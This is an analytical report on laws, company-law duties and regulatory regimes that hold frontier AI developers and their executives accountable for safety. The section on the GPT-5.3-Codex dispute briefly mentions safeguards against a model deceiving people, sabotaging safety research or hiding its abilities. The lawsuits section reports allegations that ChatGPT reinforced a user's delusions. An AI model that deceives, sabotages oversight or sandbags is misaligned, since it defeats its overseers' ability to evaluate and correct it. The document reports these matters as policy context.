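Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change to the framework, with a justification. A company could apparently loosen a limit in its framework, launch a model the next day and publish the new limit a few weeks later. This would be risky, because the company must summarise at launch how it followed the framework, and that summary can't be misleading.

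A third way to limit the legal risk is to keep a voluntary policy separate from the framework written for the law, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. An RSO who neglected the six duties in Anthropic's voluntary policy would not necessarily put the company in breach of SB 53. This separation may encourage a company to set itself harder goals, since it can miss one without being taken to court. The ban on misleading statements still covers anything a developer claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic couldn't safely claim to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it.

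It is hard to tell whether the law has already made companies promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it gave other reasons, so the timing is weak evidence. The law still gives companies an incentive to promise less, and the obvious remedy is for it to set some minimum content for their commitments.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

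The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own *Preparedness Framework* and therefore California's AI safety law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both the accusation and OpenAI's response. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the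 model.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had not found such autonomy in the model using proxy tests, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report.

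Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because the company has no definitive test for it and one of its less advanced models had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Midas Project also thought OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

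OpenAI may well be right about what it originally meant, but it published the clarification together with the model it was needed for, which weakens its defence. If a developer can settle the meaning of its own rules on launch day, the rules don't bind it much. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. An honest misreading could therefore still be a violation, although presumably a less severe one, and the size of the penalty depends on severity.

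The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding has become public. In September, the Midas Project made another allegation, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called OpenAI's possible violation of SB 53 embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". If the attorney general proved a violation, OpenAI would pay the penalty, not the members of its Safety Advisory Group or whoever made the final decision.

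### New York wants a contact, not a responsible executive

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the 2025 bill with SB 53, the New York bill would have banned the deployment of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have required each developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance.

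Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the governor's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced most of the bill with California's rules.

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or having good reason to believe it has. The final law includes neither third-party audits nor whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety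 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The provision for named senior personnel was also removed. Large developers must now register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and give it the names of three contacts. The first contact is responsible only for receiving government inquiries and needs no authority over a launch. The office keeps the contacts' details off its public list.

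New York improved on California in two smaller ways. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which makes a vague promise somewhat riskier. The new office can also write rules and consider asking for more information, including after an incident. It could perhaps use that power to ask who approved a launch and what they had read, which would restore much of what the legislature removed.

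### Illinois will audit whether safety staff have power

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's own version, SB 315, in July 2026. Registration begins in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The law's fines match New York's, and its whistleblower rules closely follow California's.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* introduces an annual audit. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

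The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules. No other provision in the three state laws bears as directly on named safety executives. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects auditors to examine whether these senior personnel have enough authority and resources, and suggests that companies might appoint a chief AI safety officer and set up board oversight.

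An auditor could therefore find that a head of safety can only advise, or that an RSO has no protected budget. Either finding would be awkward for the company but wouldn't necessarily show a violation, because SB 315 requires an assessment of how much power these people have without setting a minimum.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, who will probably want the job again next year. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of candidates, since accounting firms tend to lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers tend to lack auditing experience.

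Illinois has brought back the audit from California's SB 1047. The outside lead auditor has to sign the report and certify the results, but no executive at the developer has to sign anything comparable. SB 1047 would have required a signature from the company's head of technology.

### Europe separates the people who take risks from those who monitor them

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws and carries much larger fines. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that provide these models must assess and reduce the risk, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

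A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Under Commitment 8 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories promise to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation", give the people responsible enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

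The Code's detailed measures distinguish four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A large company is presumed to have divided them properly if it does the following, as appropriate to the risks:

- It gives oversight to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- It makes the executives who run research and products responsible for the risks that their work creates, and they pass on narrower responsibilities to the managers below them.
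- It gives the monitoring job to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or products.
- It assigns someone, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board assurance that the system works.

This comes close to Thompson's idea of an overseer with a separate mandate. It also deals sensibly with the problem of many hands, because the executive who builds a risky model can't leave the risk to the safety department. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to qualify as the oversight body. Anthropic's RSO would have trouble qualifying as the independent monitor if the same person was also the chief science officer, as Jared Kaplan was. A company that departs from the list has to argue that its own arrangement is good enough.

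The measure on resources covers staff, money, information and computing power. Safety tests on a large model need a lot of computing power, and product teams want the same chips. None of the state laws deals with this.

Risk culture is harder to define, so the Code gives examples of evidence: leaders explain the framework to staff; employees can challenge decisions; anonymous surveys find that employees feel comfortable raising concerns; pay and promotion don't reward excessive risk; and the company doesn't retaliate against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. A survey is better evidence than management's own account of its openness, although a company could coach its staff beforehand.

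These rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

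The fine is large enough to make a board pay attention, but the company pays it. If an executive neglects the monitoring job, the Commission can act against the company but has no power under these rules to fine or ban the executive. It can at least find out how the company divided the work, because a signatory's framework must describe who is responsible for what.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
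|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028; registration from 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who checks | Emergency office reviews reports; attorney general can sue | New office in the financial regulator; attorney general can sue | Annual outside auditor; attorney general can sue | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
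| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for safety staff | None in the Act | Yes, for safety staff | Yes, under the EU's general whistleblower rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Named individuals | None required | Three contacts for inquiries | Three contacts; auditor assesses the power of senior safety staff | Code expects a senior monitor who doesn't run research or products |

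### What a victim can claim

A hospital that lost a week of operations would receive nothing from these fines. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty for violating a framework. All three states leave other law unchanged, so the hospital could still sue the developer for negligence or bring any other claim it had before the Acts.

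California has made one such defence harder. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes AB 316, a separate law that stops companies from arguing in civil cases that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore can't assign part of the responsibility to its own model. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

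Older laws may also give officials more grounds for action than the new ones. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy law, even though the attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules.

### Federal law and pending bills

Congress could pre-empt much of this by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, but it was still deadlocked in August 2026, according to The Next Web. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't itself repeal a state law. A second order, in June 2026, created a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins notes that the review is voluntary.

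The states have prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California and New York may let companies follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own Act only if that standard also requires independent audits.

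OpenAI wants the states to adopt compatible laws that eventually become a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, has called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and expects a chance to pass one in early 2027. Such a law could be much stronger than SB 53, but it could also pre-empt the Illinois audit requirement before any auditor has examined how much power safety executives have.

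The Senate bill on hacking by AI agents that Graham reported on targets developers and operators. These will usually be companies, which can't be imprisoned. Whether the bill would apply to an executive depends on how it treats the people who make a company's decisions and what it requires them to have known.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A careless developer could then avoid liability partly by publishing the kind of documents that SB 315 will require anyway. SB 315 doesn't include this protection.

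## Directors' and officers' duties in company law

The AI statutes fine companies, but company law can make directors and officers personally liable. For safety failures, this liability arises mainly from the oversight duty, which requires them to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and to respond to its warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs this duty for their directors and officers.

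Directors owe this duty to the company. If they neglect it, the company has a claim against them, but they are unlikely to sue themselves. A shareholder can therefore sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that too many of the directors couldn't consider the request impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Courts decide whether the shareholder has met this requirement before the shareholder can question anyone under oath. Most of the important rulings are therefore about whether a suit could go ahead rather than whether anyone had to pay.

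### A duty that is hard to breach

The modern duty of oversight comes from a case about Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees. Federal law banned payments to doctors for referring Medicare and Medicaid patients. Prosecutors alleged that Caremark had paid one Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about $250 million in total. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

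Under a 1963 ruling, directors with no cause for suspicion didn't need to run a "corporate system of espionage". Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, decided that they must still keep themselves informed, by trying in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. But only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable, and Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. He thought there was very little chance that Caremark's directors had breached the duty, and he approved a settlement that cost them nothing. The shareholders, who had originally wanted some directors to give up stock options, got a compliance committee and some new reporting rules instead.

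Allen also distinguished failing to monitor from deciding badly. If directors reach a decision in good faith and through a rational process, a judge can't hold them liable for it, even if the judge thinks the decision was stupid. Lawyers call this the business judgment rule. Because of it, directors of an AI company who read an alarming test report, discuss it properly and approve the launch anyway are usually at less legal risk than directors who never ask for the report.

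Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in a case about AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches. AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Two men had used accounts at the bank to defraud more than 40 investors. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, set out two ways to breach the oversight duty:

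- The directors utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they don't learn of risks that need their attention.

In either case, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. This bad-faith requirement defeats most claims. Even gross negligence is not enough. Shareholders have to allege specific facts about what directors knew, and they usually have only the company's formal records to draw on.

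The court upheld the dismissal of the AmSouth shareholders' suit because the bank had a compliance system, even though that system had plainly failed. The officer responsible for compliance with anti-money-laundering rules led a department of 19 and gave the board a presentation every year. A board committee also reviewed the programme every quarter.

Appointing a named safety executive may help protect directors from liability without making the board more accountable. AmSouth's compliance officer did not stop the fraud, but having one helped the directors' defence. Similarly, a board could appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), hear one presentation a year and be fairly safe from the claim that it had no reporting system, even if the RSO had no real power.

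### Ice cream and aircraft

Shareholders did better against Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, in 2015. According to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019), three people died and a total recall brought the company close to bankruptcy. Blue Bell also laid off more than a third of its workforce. Its board had no food safety committee and set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and managers had not passed on inspectors' bad reports.

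The directors replied that Blue Bell was subject to food regulation and had followed it. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that this defense failed because a company can comply with regulations on paper while its board monitors nothing. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously let the suit continue. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so having no board-level system to monitor it could amount to bad faith. The parties later settled for $60 million.

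Boeing, a much larger company than Blue Bell, had the same gap in oversight. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors did not regularly discuss it. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the shareholders, the board treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. In 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, let the claims against the directors proceed on both grounds, that they had no system for overseeing safety and that they ignored the warning from the first crash. JD Supra reports that the case then settled for $237.5 million. Neither the Blue Bell case nor the Boeing case went to trial, so no court made a final finding of bad faith against the directors.

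### Officers have the duty too

*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) extended the oversight duty to officers for matters within their own areas. Shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Under the ruling, officers must make a good-faith effort to get the information they need, deal with warnings in their area and report upward what the board should know.

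The breadth of an officer's duty of oversight depends on the job. As Skadden's *The Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers, Like Directors, Owe a Duty of Oversight* (2023) notes, Laster contrasted the CEO's "company-wide remit" with the narrower responsibilities of other officers. But even a finance chief who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law can't dismiss it as another department's problem.

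At an AI developer, the CEO's duty would cover every catastrophic risk. A head of safety who is legally an officer would have a duty covering the safety framework. Hiding a bad test result from the board could breach that duty, but honestly misjudging the result would not.

Five weeks after the first ruling, the court dismissed the whole McDonald's suit. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains that the directors had responded to the warnings by taking part in a programme of new policies, training, outside consultants and a hotline, and that the board had eventually fired Fairhurst. Harassment continued, but Laster asked only whether the directors had made a good-faith effort.

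Once the directors were cleared, the shareholders could not justify failing to ask them to sue Fairhurst, so Laster also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst. Simpson Thacher thinks the dismissal raises questions about the earlier ruling's weight as precedent. The dismissal also limits the ruling's practical value, because an officer who ignores warnings is fairly safe from shareholder suits as long as the board is impartial and chooses not to sue.

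### Breaking the law or taking a risk

Allen wrote about losses from breaking the law, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to extend the oversight duty to ordinary business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about the mortgage market. In 2022 it dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. Cybersecurity reporting to the board was poor, but the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors knowingly let the company break the law or otherwise acted in bad faith.

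If a hacker misuses a model and the developer has broken no law, the case looks more like SolarWinds than like Blue Bell. A shareholder could respond that catastrophic risk is as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker, and cite the developer's own safety framework as an admission of this. That is a good argument, but the law already closely regulated the food safety that Blue Bell's directors were overseeing.

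California's SB 53 helps the shareholder here because it makes breaching a published framework illegal. Directors can't simply treat the fine as the price of an early launch. Holland cited acting with intent to violate the law as an example of bad faith. Directors who knowingly approve a launch that breaches the framework would therefore risk losing the protection of the business judgment rule, so the statute may have more effect through company law than through its fines.

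### Two invented AI boards

Suppose an AI developer's board meets six times a year. Over two years, its minutes cover revenue, chip supply and hiring, but never safety test results. The board has no safety committee, and the safety team reports only to the CEO. The company then launches the model from the earlier hypothetical, whose filter misses 5% of disguised hacking requests although the framework allows only 1%. After the attack on the hospital, the company pays a large settlement.

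A shareholder would argue that the board had no system for overseeing the company's most important risk. The directors could reply that the company had published a framework and filed its reports with California, but Blue Bell's directors lost a very similar argument. The shareholder could also cite the breach of the framework as a violation of law. This suit would have a decent chance of surviving a motion to dismiss.

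A shareholder's oversight claim would be much weaker if the head of safety had given the board even a short annual presentation. The shareholder would then have to show that the directors knew the presentations were inadequate, and AmSouth's directors escaped liability even though the bank's compliance system had failed badly.

At a second company, the board does get safety reports. On Monday the head of safety sends the directors a memo about the 5% result and recommends a delay. The minutes of Wednesday's board meeting record that the directors "received" the memo and moved on to the next item. The company launches on Thursday.

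Here the shareholder would claim that the directors ignored a warning. They clearly received it, and the minutes support the inference that they did nothing. But the shareholder must also show that they chose not to act, and that this choice was serious enough to count as bad faith. Neglecting one memo might just be carelessness. If the directors had received the same warning at three meetings in a row, carelessness would be much less believable. Ignoring even one memo could be enough to show bad faith if it stated that the launch would break the law.

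The directors could have protected themselves with little effort on Wednesday by asking the CEO for a plan to fix the filter and recording the request. If they honestly believed the plan would bring the filter within the limit before the launch, they would probably not be liable even if it failed. The oversight duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to respond to warnings, but only a weak one to make sure the response is adequate.

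### What changes for a public benefit corporation

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh profit, the company's stated purpose, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A hospital that loses its network because someone misused the company's model seems to count as affected. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to such people on account of those interests, so the hospital can't sue them for getting the balance wrong.

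Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily hold. OpenAI had not gone public when it restructured in October 2025. At its valuation then of about $500 billion, a 2% stake was worth $10 billion, so only the nonprofit, Microsoft and a few other very large investors could realistically have sued.

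Winning a lawsuit over the balancing duty would be even harder. An informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies the duty if any person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself create a conflict, so a founder with billions of dollars at stake can still vote on a delay. Without a conflict, a director's failure to balance counts as bad faith only if the company's charter provides for it.

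These rules protect directors who strike a questionable balance. They don't obviously protect directors who fail to monitor, because a board that never sees a safety report can hardly have made an informed decision. An ordinary oversight claim probably avoids the minimum stake as well, since that rule covers only suits to enforce balancing. A PBC's stated purpose might even strengthen the claim. It would be difficult for Anthropic's directors to argue that safety is a side issue when the company's purpose is the responsible development of AI. (OpenAI's directors must also put the mission first on safety questions, under a promise that state attorneys general can enforce.)

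Company law still treats harm to outsiders mostly as a cost to the company. Suppose hackers use a model to do $50 million of damage to several hospitals, and the developer settles with the hospitals for $5 million. In an oversight suit, a shareholder could try to recover the $5 million from the directors, along with any fines and legal costs. The shareholder could not recover the other $45 million, because the developer never paid it. The hospitals would get nothing from the suit, and if they had never made a claim, the developer might have had no loss to recover.

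Insolvency is a partial exception because it lets a developer's creditors, including a hospital with an unpaid court judgment against it, bring a derivative suit. Any money recovered would still go to the company first, and the hospital would have to share it with the other creditors.

### Who actually pays

A Delaware company can put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Since August 2022, companies have been able to extend this protection to senior officers, except in derivative suits. Exculpation can't cover bad faith or disloyalty, and the oversight duty is part of the duty of loyalty, so the clause gives no protection against a proven oversight claim. It does block most claims of less serious fault, which is one reason shareholders have to allege bad faith.

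The company can also indemnify executives who acted in good faith. It can pay their legal fees and, when an outsider sues, the damages. In a derivative suit, it generally can't pay the damages, because they are owed to the company itself.

Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement on behalf of Boeing's directors. Directors' insurance policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a court has finally established it, so directors who settle keep their cover. Everyone therefore has a reason to settle, because the company gets its money, the shareholders' lawyers get their fees, and the directors keep their savings. The settlement compensates the company, but it probably deters directors much less than its size suggests.

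Some insurers may not want to cover directors and officers at AI companies. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a clause it could add to directors' policies to exclude AI-related claims. If such exclusions became common, AI executives would have more of their own money at risk, although a rich developer could probably find cover elsewhere or set up its own insurer.

In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to prepare oversight suits. Shareholders usually begin by asking to inspect the company's records, as the Blue Bell shareholder did. The amended law mostly limits them to formal documents, such as board minutes and materials given to directors. Emails and chat messages, where engineers are most likely to write what they really think, are now much harder to get.

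A safety executive who wants a warning to count should therefore address it to the board, which makes it a record that shareholders can request. Shareholders could probably also request the quarterly staff reports that directors receive under SB 53.

### Suing the executive directly

People harmed by an AI product can avoid these obstacles by suing under ordinary injury law. Executives can be liable for wrongs they personally took part in, but not just for running the company. Several families have brought such suits.

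In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the founders were personally at fault.

Two later suits name Sam Altman. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of Adams's son before he killed her. The estate claims that Altman personally overrode safety objections to release a model sooner. Both suits were pending at the start of 2026.

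The estate's allegation is about who made a deployment decision and what that person knew. It would be much easier to prove or disprove if a named safety executive had been required to approve the launch or object in writing. Such a record could also clear a CEO who had followed the executive's advice.

### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

The best-known case against AI executives ended without a ruling on their conduct. Elon Musk, who left OpenAI in 2018, sued Altman, company president Greg Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business on the nonprofit. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* identifies the claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense). Musk wasn't suing as a shareholder on the company's behalf, and the case didn't concern the oversight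 duty.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk vowed to appeal.

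Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury decided only that the three-year limit for bringing the claims had passed. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, so the verdict for Altman and Brockman is not evidence that they did nothing wrong.

Time limits could also bar some oversight suits. Delaware courts generally allow three years for these claims, usually counted from the breach, not the harm. Directors who ignored a warning about a model in 2026 and left the board a year later might be protected from suit if the model first did serious damage in 2031, unless they had concealed what they knew.

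## What other industries learned from naming responsible managers

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, every firm must tell British financial regulators which manager is responsible for what. The regulators therefore know in advance which manager to ask, and they don't have to wait for shareholders to sue. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, uses the regime to keep banks and insurers sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses it to police how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

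Parliament created the regime because senior bankers had avoided responsibility for the 2008 financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The parliamentary commission that proposed it said that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", as quoted in the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

### Who answers for what in a British bank

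Senior managers include the chief executive and the heads of finance and operations. They also include some non-executives, such as the chairs of the board and of its audit, risk and pay committees. Each has a Statement of Responsibilities, which lists that person's duties. The firm must also produce a Management Responsibilities Map, which shows how all the jobs fit together.

Some subjects tend not to be part of anyone's job, so the regulators publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities" that a firm must assign to somebody. They include the firm's culture, its whistleblowing arrangements and its use of outside suppliers. One senior manager is responsible for making the regime itself work. If a manager is unexpectedly absent, a stand-in can normally serve for up to 12 weeks without the regulators' approval.

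Senior managers don't have to guarantee a good result. To punish one under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator must prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened;
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but ministers dropped this requirement before it took effect. Managers can delegate work as long as they choose a suitable person and supervise the work.

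In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, moved their accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB got enough assurance that its main IT supplier was ready. The two regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

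TSB's mistake resembles a premature model launch, and the reasonable-steps test would apply in much the same way to the hypothetical faulty hacking filter. A head of safety who learned on Monday that the filter missed 5% of disguised requests could ask an engineer to fix it, but would then have to check the fix before Thursday. A memo to the CEO would probably not be enough if the head of safety had the power to hold the launch. The regulator would then ask what the CEO had done.

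### Many approvals and few fines

The regulators almost never formally refuse an application to appoint a senior manager. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146. Firms withdrew another 98, some presumably because they expected a refusal. The PRA had interviewed about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected one.

Punishment is also rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports figures that the consultancy Bovill obtained from the FCA. Between March 2016 and September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The article compares this with almost 50,000 regulated firms, which is a bit unfair because about 48,000 of them had come under the regime only in December 2019. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals over roughly the same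 period, but the cases it had finished mostly concerned older rules.

The single fine was presumably Jes Staley's. In 2018 the two regulators fined Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job.

Firms must tell the PRA when they formally warn, suspend or dismiss someone, or cut their pay, for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 104 such notices about certified staff, the risk-takers below senior management, and 16 about senior managers. Certified staff greatly outnumber senior managers, so these counts don't prove that firms go easier on senior people. If there are more than six or seven certified employees for each senior manager, senior managers were disciplined at a higher rate. But the PRA thought the total looked modest, and 16 notices among the holders of some 7,850 senior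 posts suggest that the reporting rule isn't much of a deterrent.

More recent FCA totals don't settle the matter because they include every kind of misconduct. The FCA's 188 open cases in 2024 covered 341 individuals and 162 firms, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report*. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026) reports that the FCA closed 36 cases in 2025/26, 20 of them with enforcement action. It adds that the FCA secured an estimated £82.1 million that year for consumers and investors who had lost money, which has no equivalent under the new American AI laws.

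### Did bankers behave differently?

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. About 120 of each answered, from a sample of 140 firms. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that this was less than a tenth of the institutions concerned. The bigger problem is that the PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its own rules were working, and the PRA itself advised caution for that reason.

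A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more convincing because its respondents were ordinary bank employees. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the mix of employees surveyed changed over those years, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

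Naming responsible managers may have had less effect on the staff below them. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The managers had become more cautious, but UK Finance found less evidence of change among other staff.

The PRA also checked whether the regime had affected pay. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents after which they cut a responsible person's bonus. But rules on bonuses predate the regime, and the PRA could not show that naming senior managers had any further effect on pay.

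Early reports support some of the fears about personal liability. Six months after the Senior Managers Regime began, banks reported less interest in senior jobs and more defensive behaviour by the people already in them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016). By 2020 most firms told the PRA that they could still recruit the people they needed, though some had trouble attracting technology specialists from outside finance. The PRA had no figures on how many candidates had stayed away.

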